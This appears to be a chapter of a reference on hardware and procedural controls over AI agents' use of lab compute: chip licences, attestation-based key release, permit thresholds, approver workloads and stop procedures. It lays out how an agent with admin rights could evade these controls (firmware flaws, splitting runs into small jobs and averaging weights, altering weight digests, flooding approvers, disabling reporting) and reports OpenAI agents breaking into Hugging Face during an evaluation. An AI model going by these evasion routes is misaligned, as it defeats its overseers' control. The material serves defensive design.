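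Petrie's licence is a small signed file with three fields: the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is a chip's basic unit of time, so the allowance limits how long the chip can run, whatever it is doing. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last 7.7 days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip would use it as follows:

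1. When the chip powers on, a process known as secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The chip also rejects any firmware with a version number below a stored minimum.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is valid.
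3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Researchers at RAND proposed a softer version, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows either a shutdown or a severe slowdown. Technicians could still test a slowed chip, but it would be of little use for training. At 1%, the imagined cluster's 8,192 accelerators would do the work of about 82 at full speed, and would take 500 days to do the computing in permit 0147.

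To prevent anyone from using a licence twice, the chip needs a record that nobody can erase. Petrie suggests microscopic fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that lasted about 18 days. If the issuer became worried on day 3 of a licence, it could refuse to issue another, but the chip could keep running for 15 more days.

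Petrie's alternative needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence containing that number. The chip rejects old licences because they contain the wrong number. But nobody can sign such a licence in advance, so a developer would have to hold a signing ceremony whenever machines restarted, or keep the signing key online, where an agent might be able to use it.

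### Licences for a developer's own chips

Petrie designed his system to help the US government enforce export controls. A regulator would hold the signing key and could stop issuing licences for stolen or smuggled chips. The expected attacker was therefore someone who possessed the chips and could take them apart.

For a developer guarding against its own agents, software flaws matter more and physical attacks matter less than they do for export controls. An agent might find a firmware flaw overnight, but it can't solder anything to a circuit board unless a person helps.

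The developer's approvers would hold the key that signs licences offline, as they would for run permits. They would still need the manufacturer's cooperation, because Petrie's design stores the matching public key inside the firmware. The manufacturer could sign new firmware that skipped the licence check. An agent that stole the manufacturer's signing key, or slipped a change into its next firmware release, could unlock every chip that installed the altered firmware. The developer couldn't prevent this by protecting its own network.

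Several proposals would require multiple parties to sign before a large training run could start, which is close to a run permit enforced by hardware. Ansari considers the idea speculative and says no prototype exists. It is unclear who should choose the signatories and what should happen if one doesn't respond.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people an agent affects decide how much computing its signed licence allows, although their model is for agents already in use. These people pay to support or oppose the agent's operation. The formula adds the square roots of the payments on each side and squares each total, which favours broad support over wealth. For example, five supporters who pay 4 each beat one objector who pays 36, by 100 to 36. Payments can't raise the allowance above a ceiling set by outside safety evaluations.

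Chandra and colleagues suggest that an AI lab could use a stripped-down version as an internal checkpoint. The fixed ceiling would suit training runs well, but the voting would not, because the model excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm and hasn't solved its central problem, that the agent might manipulate the voters.

### One chip or a whole run?

A licence of Petrie's kind covers one chip, whereas permit 0147 covers thousands. The approvers could license all 4,096 chips with one signature by using a Merkle tree, a structure common in security software. Their offline machine would write a licence for each chip, hash the licences in pairs, and keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remained. This takes twelve rounds, because 2<sup>12</sup> is 4,096. The approvers would sign the final hash. Each chip would receive its own licence, the signature and the twelve other hashes (384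 bytes in total) it needed to recompute the final one. Petrie's firmware would need an extra feature to read this structure.

A harder problem is that the chip's cycle count does not show what the cycles are used for. Inference services and small experiments need licences too. At noon on 4 March, in the earlier example, 7,344 of the cluster's 8,192 accelerators had authorised work. An agent that controlled all the software above the chips could use all 7,344 for its own purposes, and the licences would keep it from using only the 848 idle ones.

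Limiting communication between chips would help. Ansari describes another RAND proposal, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of authorised partners. The 2,048 inference accelerators could then form only groups of 16, and the 1,200 on small jobs only groups of eight. Besides the 4,096 accelerators under permit 0147, the agent would have 278 small groups that could barely work together.

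Ansari rates these limits as speculative when built into chips. They may also become less effective, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Even without such limits, people could stop the whole cluster by withholding the next batch of licences, just as they could stop a run whose permit is released one day at a time. With one-day licences, every accelerator would stop within a day of running time, whatever an agent had done to the scheduler.

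### Releasing keys only to approved software

A developer can also encrypt the things a run needs, such as its starting weights, and have a key server release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it has loaded approved software. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already offer this kind of key release. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. Using such areas to process sensitive data is called confidential computing.

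Suppose a machine needs the weights of Model B, the starting point for permit 0147:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads into the protected area.
2. The key server sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the random number, the software's hash and a new public key. The matching private key stays in the protected area.
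4. The server checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to Model B with the public key from the report, so only the protected area can read it.

Administrator rights don't get an agent past this check, because altered software would have a different hash. But the check protects only Model B, so an agent could still use the accelerators to train a new model from public data. A licence limits the chip's running time but leaves the weights readable to anyone who can copy the files. A developer worried about both unauthorised training and stolen weights would therefore need both the licence and the check.

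The key server would be an obvious target. The approvers could sign its list of approved software offline, but an agent that took over the server could ignore the list and hand out the keys. Running the server in its own trusted execution environment would make this harder.

Ansari reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing didn't yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which would rule out using it for large training runs. That finding relies on a 2025 source, and NVIDIA had indicated that its next generation would add support, so the limit may no longer apply.

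### Guarantee processors and security blocks

A second processor that monitors the accelerator might be able to distinguish approved runs from unapproved ones, which a cycle counter can't do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes pairing accelerators with a "guarantee processor" that checks their work against a set of rules. In the strongest design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, so it doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports. It could count the operations in a run that used many chips. Changing the rules would require approval from a minimum number of people or organisations named in advance, much like issuing a run permit.

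*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure enclosure around both processors that would erase the secret keys inside if someone tried to open it. The enclosure could also destroy the accelerator by blowing a large number of fuses.

Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into new chips, or other companies could attach one to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card. Petrie and Aarne expect the built-in version to be more secure but slow to arrive. They estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

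*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and stop performing it when their allowance ran out. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

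The main version of this design would be awkward for approvers who keep their key offline. Each block on a chip has no allowance at power-on, and generates a random number that its next licence must match. With 10,000 blocks on each of 4,096 chips, people would have to carry about 41 million numbers, or 655 megabytes, to the offline machine after every full restart.

Petrie also describes blocks that use a counter instead of the random number. The counter's next values are predictable, so people could sign licences in advance and keep them in a safe. About 2,000 fuses per block would be enough for daily licences over five years.

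These transistor counts and timelines are design estimates. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power from outside, which might help people notice unapproved work but wouldn't stop it.

### Vendor features and legislation in late 2026

Manufacturers and American lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips. NVIDIA (2026) made its Fleet Intelligence service generally available in May. A program on each server sends data about the GPUs' health, use and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud, and the service can verify the integrity of the GPUs' firmware. It can also confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

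On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's monitoring service can't disable a GPU. It could still warn a developer if someone tampered with a chip's firmware. An agent with administrator rights could shut down the reporting program, so the developer should treat missing reports as an alarm.

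Software can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The method is useful against smugglers but does little to stop an agent that misuses chips in the building where they belong.

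The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version didn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and it counted some existing business practices as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had put the act in its annual defence bill, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

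Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent the act needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Neither method prevents a chip from running without permission, so a developer that wanted licences would still have to persuade a manufacturer to build licensing into its chips.

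### Firmware flaws and physical attacks

If firmware enforces the licence, one mistake in a signed release could unlock every chip that runs it. Even after a fix, an agent with administrator rights could reinstall the flawed version until someone raised the chip's minimum version number. Petrie recommends raising that number after each security fix and using attestation to confirm that every chip has been updated.

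Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some graphics cards in 2021. That precedent isn't encouraging, because in March of that year NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of the cards.

Physical attacks can bypass the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker who replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. An attacker would have to do this to each chip separately, which gives some protection to a cluster with thousands of chips.

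Attestation is more fragile in this respect. In 2025 researchers reported that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several trusted execution environments by placing fairly cheap equipment between the processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with a stolen key could forge a report from an approved machine and request Model B's key from the key server. The server should therefore accept reports only from processors on the developer's own list. Otherwise an agent could pay a stranger to break a similar machine elsewhere and use its signing key.

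Agents wouldn't always need human help to break a chip's protections. Ansari lists weaknesses in Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Attackers could exploit all three by running software on the machine. Intel issued fixes, but a developer should expect agents to look for more flaws of this kind.

### Older chips and lost keys

Most accelerators now in use would need new firmware before they could check a licence, and security blocks can't be added to a finished chip. A developer can disconnect older machines in its own cluster from the fast training network, but it can't do this for rented accelerators. During the years when both kinds of chip are in use, an agent that could pay for computing elsewhere would choose chips without the check.

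If the developer loses its signing key, its chips stop when their last licences expire. At an assumed $30,000 each, the cluster's 8,192 accelerators would cost about $246 million to replace. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key and requiring a quorum to use it, much like ICANN's arrangements.

Recovery from a lost or stolen private key depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. If it is in firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new one, but this also leaves a way to bypass the licence through the manufacturer. Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into their circuits, which prevents that bypass but means a lost private key can't be replaced. A thief who stole the private key could sign licences for as long as the chips lasted. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage.

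An agent that couldn't forge licences might still stop the cluster by blocking their delivery. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days. This would leave time to deliver the next one by another route, if necessary on a storage device carried by hand, but it would also slow down a deliberate stop.

NVIDIA opposes building chips that can refuse to run. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects to mandatory location checks on similar grounds.

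The objection is strongest against a secret switch, or a single key that works on every customer's chips, because one theft could affect hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. It is weaker against an optional lock whose key belongs to the chips' owner, because losing the key would harm only that owner. The lock would still add code to the firmware, and any flaw in that code could affect customers who never turned the lock on. A developer could limit its risk by requiring licences only for the accelerators on its training network. Customer services would then keep running if the key were lost, but an agent that took over the inference machines could use them without a licence.

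## How much human approval can a research cluster bear?

Someone has to decide which jobs need a signature, whether it unlocks a chip or admits a job. The simplest rule is to require a permit for any job above a threshold number of accelerators or accelerator-hours. Lowering the threshold sends more ordinary experiments to the approvers, which slows research and tires them, but raising it leaves more computing power under standing quota, where an agent can use it without asking anyone. The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers, not measurements from a real cluster.

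### The approvers' working day

Suppose a cluster receives 20,000 jobs a day and 0.5% of them exceed the approval threshold, so 100 need approval. If two approvers each spend six minutes on every request, approval takes 100 × 2 × 6 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 person-hours a day. Four people could handle that by each reviewing for five hours a day.

Six minutes is enough to read a permit's ten fields and ask a question or two, but not to read code. If one request in ten, or ten a day, contained new code that took an expert four hours to check, the checks would add 40 person-hours a day and triple the review workload.

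Agents could greatly increase the approval workload. If they submitted ten times as many jobs and the same share exceeded the threshold, the approvers would face 1,000 requests and 200 person-hours of work a day. If the company still had only four approvers, each would have 36 seconds per request and would have to decide from the summary alone.

A tenfold rise in job submissions is plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code also don't measure job submissions, but an agent can submit a job about as easily as it can write a function.

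The hardware limits how many large jobs can run. The cluster's 8,192 accelerators supply 196,608 accelerator-hours a day, so 1,000 large jobs in a day would average fewer than 200 accelerator-hours each, even if nothing else ran. The number of requests has no similar limit, because an agent can make one with almost no effort. The cluster should therefore deduct each request from a project's budget before the approvers see it, and refuse any request that the budget can't cover. Researchers and their agents would then have to pick the experiments they most wanted, instead of leaving the approvers to sort through all of them.

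### What unapproved jobs add up to

Raising the threshold shortens the queue immediately, but it can let a very large amount of computing run without approval. If a company with a bigger cluster lets each of 500 identities use 64 accelerators without approval, together they can use 500 × 64 × 24 = 768,000 accelerator-hours a day. In about 31 hours, they could use as much as permit 0147 allows in ten days.

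If each accelerator does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's advertised peak, the daily total is

768,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

At that rate the 500 identities would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about nine days without anyone's approval. That is a serious amount of computing, since under the European Union's AI Act a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

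One agent probably couldn't put all of this compute into a single model. Groups of 64 accelerators without a fast connection between them train a large model less efficiently than one connected pool. But each group can train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, save the weights to a shared folder, and continue from the average of all the groups' weights. An agent could also use most of the groups to generate training data for one of them.

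Cutting the quota to eight accelerators per identity would stretch the nine days to 72, as long as agents couldn't create more identities.

### Totals, linked jobs and the history of weights

A limit on total unapproved computing doesn't depend on how many accounts an agent has. On the imagined cluster, 150 named machines with 1,200 accelerators could accept small jobs without a permit, while every other machine would require one. At full capacity, the 150 machines would need about 241 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An agent that took over the scheduler would face the same limit if each machine checked permits itself.

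Even 1,200 accelerators are more than anyone would want to give to one unapproved experiment, so the cluster also has to count related jobs together. Matching code digests is a poor way to find them, since an agent can change a comment in each copy. Matching owners works better, if the cluster counts a researcher's agents and sub-agents as the researcher. It is safer to group jobs by whether they can exchange data. If jobs without a permit can write only to their own project's storage and can't connect to other projects' jobs, an agent can't easily combine weights across projects, and the cluster can apply the threshold to each project's total. This would be less convenient for researchers, who could no longer drop a file into another team's folder.

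Jobs can also follow one another. The fifteen 48-hour jobs that make a 30-day run on the CAIS cluster might each look small to a check that examines them separately. To catch this, the cluster can keep a running total for every set of weights. If *u*(*j*) is the number of accelerator-hours that job *j* used, then the total for weights *w* is

*L*(*w*) = Σ *u*(*j*),

where the sum covers every job that contributed to *w* since people last approved its weights. The cluster should count each job once, even if *w* is the average of two models that both descend from it.

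An eight-accelerator job that runs for 48 hours uses 384 accelerator-hours. With a limit of 5,000 accelerator-hours, thirteen such jobs could run in a row, using 4,992, and the fourteenth would need a permit. The storage service that records checkpoints for restarts could also keep these totals. An agent could give a file of weights a new digest by changing one number in it, so the cluster should require a permit for any weights the service has no record of.

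This leaves two gaps. An agent can train a new model on an old one's answers without loading the old weights, so *L* starts from zero unless the service also tracks where training data came from. A few hours of extra training can also change how a strong model behaves, so a limit on hours misses some of the runs that approvers would most want to see. To catch these, the cluster could require approval for any job that trains the company's strongest models, however small.

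### Free jobs, project budgets and permits

With those limits in place, the company can stop treating every job above one threshold alike. It could use three tiers:

| Tier | What jobs may use | What people approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free small jobs | Up to eight accelerators each, on 150 named machines | Nothing in advance | Small jobs can add up if the cluster fails to link them |
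| Project budget | 15,000 accelerator-hours a month per project | The project's aims, its models and its total | An agent can do other work within the project |
| Run permit | The amount in the permit | One specified run | Waiting, and requests that approvers don't understand |

Under the single threshold, 100 requests a day, each reviewed by two people for six minutes, take 600 person-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose instead that 40 project budgets cover nearly all of those jobs, and two approvers spend an hour each on every budget once a month, for a total of 80 person-hours. If six larger runs a month need their own permits, and three approvers spend four hours each on every one, that adds 72 person-hours. The total is 152 person-hours, about a quarter of the original load, and each approver spends at least an hour on a decision instead of six minutes.

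The middle tier carries most of the risk. It resembles the project approvals on the CAIS cluster but, importantly, adds a cap. An agent that misused one project's budget would have about 1.5% of the hours in permit 0147. An agent that misused all 40 budgets would have 600,000 hours, or 61%, which is too much to leave available for a month. Releasing the budgets weekly would cut the hours it could use before people looked again by roughly three-quarters.

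People should also sign the budgets offline, so that an agent can't raise one. One monthly ceremony would be enough to sign all 40.

### Tiered approval on Microsoft's network

Microsoft has run something similar for the agents that help operate its cloud network. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system with more than 20 agents and three levels of access:

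- Agents have standing permission to read data and diagnose faults.
- Changes to configuration need a temporary grant of at most eight hours. Agents can make these changes only through a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people wrote, reviewed and tested beforehand.
- Changes to production equipment need approval from several people for each operation, and an agent can't start the approval process.

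An agent can do only what the person who delegated the task is permitted to do, and its own limits narrow that further.

Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes in eight months of use. The system blocked all 47 attempts they counted to gain extra privileges, and it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the 450 agent operations a day in their results, that would be one or two wrong refusals a day, which engineers could probably tolerate. Letting each team write the access rules for its own tools cut the median time for changing a rule from 5.3 days to 0.8. The shorter wait is useful because people tend to work around a control that takes a week to correct.

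The security results deserve more caution because the developers are reporting on their own system and can count only the attempts they detected. They also don't report how many multi-person approvals there were or how long each one took, which a cluster owner would most want to know. The whole system is online, so it would not meet this reference's test, which assumes an agent that controls every networked machine.

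A training cluster is also a harder case than a network, because a research agent gets very little done without starting jobs. A network agent can do a lot of useful work by reading, so Microsoft could reserve approval for the minority of operations that change something. On a cluster, the closest equivalent to a playbook is a template for a known training recipe, but new research often doesn't fit one.

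### Does faster research make approval too expensive?

Twenty person-hours of approval a day cost $3,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That adds less than 1% to the cost of the cluster, which is about $393,000 a day at the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. Waiting for approval costs more than the labour, and that cost grows as the rest of the work gets faster.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR's researchers. They thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting people.

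The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

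Suppose the doubling is roughly right, and a ten-day run needs five days of preparation and one day of approval. Approval takes 6% of the total time. If AI halves the preparation, that share rises to 7%, a negligible increase. Approval would add no delay if the approvers handled the request during an earlier run.

Waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the time in short experiments. If a researcher spends two hours preparing an experiment, an hour waiting for approval and an hour running it, the wait is 25% of the total. If an agent cuts the preparation to 12 minutes, the wait is 45%. An agent that could otherwise run experiments all night would have to wait until the office opened for someone to approve the next one. These delays are the best argument for project budgets and against requiring permits for small jobs.

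Opponents of approval can fairly add that a week's delay loses more progress when progress is twice as fast, and that competitors may not accept the same delay. But a mistaken run also has a larger effect when research is faster, and some delay may be welcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development while METR's study was under way. Delay also slows safety research, though, so it is a blunt way to slow development.

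METR's findings create a second problem for thresholds. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic was getting more improvement from the compute it had. If so, a threshold fixed in accelerator-hours would let through more capable runs every year. If methods became three times as efficient, a limit of 5,000 hours would allow runs that used to take 15,000. To keep the limit equally strict, Anthropic would have to lower it to about 1,700 hours, which would send more jobs to the approvers just as agents were submitting more of them.

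### Keeping a person involved

Nobody could approve everything agents do at the scale Anthropic runs them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well the company oversees its agents, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the figures for August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000.

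Spending six seconds on each of those billion decisions would have taken people about 1.7 million hours, or a month's work for some 11,000 people. Anthropic instead has a second system that reviews agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

Fifty cases a week is manageable, but software selects them, so people see only what the software flags as worrying. A permit threshold selects cases by size, which a machine can measure without judging what an agent intends. The two methods would probably miss different things, and a cluster could use both.

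MeriTalk (2026) reports that American officials at a conference on 21 October disagreed about human involvement. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict AI agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

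Rojas and Phogat were discussing government offices, but both positions apply to a cluster. Anthropic's figures support Rojas if "every step" means every action. Phogat's rule is still practical for the few decisions that commit thousands of accelerators.

### Absent approvers and broken devices

Even a careful approval process can fail because too few people are available to sign. If each of the five approvers is independently available 80% of the time, at least three will be available 94% of the time.

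The rule proposed earlier, that signatures must come from three different groups including one outside the company, makes this much worse. The example panel has only one outsider, so a permit needs that person and at least two of the other four. Enough of them will be available only 78% of the time. Adding a second outsider raises this to 93%.

A larger panel can reach a quorum more often, but it is also more likely to let a bad request through. With seven approvers and no rule about groups, at least three would be available 99.5% of the time. But if a bad request goes to every approver and each has an independent one in ten chance of missing it, the chance that three or more miss it rises from 0.9% with five approvers to 2.6% with seven. It would be better to keep the panel small and publish a rota, so that researchers can plan large runs around the days that have a quorum.

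Signing devices fail too. If the approvers share one HSM, the company needs a second at another site, as ICANN has. If each approver has a personal device, one failure removes only one person. A fault in a whole product line is more dangerous, so each approver should have one device from each of two manufacturers, with a separate key on each, and the cluster should count the two keys as one person. If three approvers instead had devices only from one manufacturer and two had devices only from the other, a fault in the first manufacturer's devices would leave only two working signers.

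Microsoft's system has a related weakness. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can work only while the person who delegated the task has an active session, which causes trouble when something breaks after hours. A signed permit avoids this because the signature remains valid after the approver logs off.

Urgent safety work is the hardest case for availability. If staff discover at night that a model is behaving dangerously, they may need hundreds of accelerators to test it before morning. In a sample week in July, Anthropic allocated about 6% of its AI research computing to safety work, according to Mint. On the imagined cluster, 6% would be about 490 accelerators. The approvers could sign permits in advance to run a fixed set of tests on that many accelerators, and the duty team could keep the permits in a safe. These jobs should be able to read a model's weights but not save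 new ones, so that nobody could use an emergency permit to train a model.

Calling a job safety work shouldn't be enough to exempt it from human approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that was meant to measure dangerous abilities. An emergency permit for such an evaluation should grant no internet access, and any test that needs it should wait for the approvers.

### Why stopping should be easier

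A mistaken stop is usually cheap to reverse. If someone halts the run under permit 0147 for 12 hours, the company loses 49,152 accelerator-hours, worth about $98,000 at $2 each. It also loses up to an hour's work, worth about $8,000, if the run saves checkpoints hourly. A mistaken start may be impossible to reverse, because deleting a dangerous model's weights doesn't help once someone has copied them.

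A company should need much weaker evidence to stop a run than to start one. If it expected a bad run to do $20 million of damage, a stop that cost $106,000 would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad run was above about 0.5%. Most stops at that threshold would be false alarms, and the company would have to accept them without blaming whoever ordered them. OpenAI's slow response to the alerts in June and July suggests that hesitating is a more likely failure than stopping too readily.

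These costs support the earlier suggestion that one person on duty should be able to stop a run. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal similarly said at the October conference that employees responsible for an agent need a kill switch, according to MeriTalk.

Resuming a run should take more authority than stopping it. If the person on duty could also restart the run alone, an agent in that person's session could undo the stop. Two approvers could use their offline devices to sign a short order to resume. The original permit would still be valid, so they would only have to decide whether the reason for stopping still applied. If researchers had changed the code in the meantime, the run would need a new permit.

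An agent that gained the power to stop runs could do so repeatedly, perhaps until frustrated staff switched off the permit check to get their work done. Limiting the number of stops would be a poor defence, since people may need to stop everything in a real emergency. The company could instead cancel the compromised key, give the person on duty a new one and require two signatures to resume each run. A stop order should also leave the cluster's monitors and logs running, so that an agent can't use it to hide what it does next.
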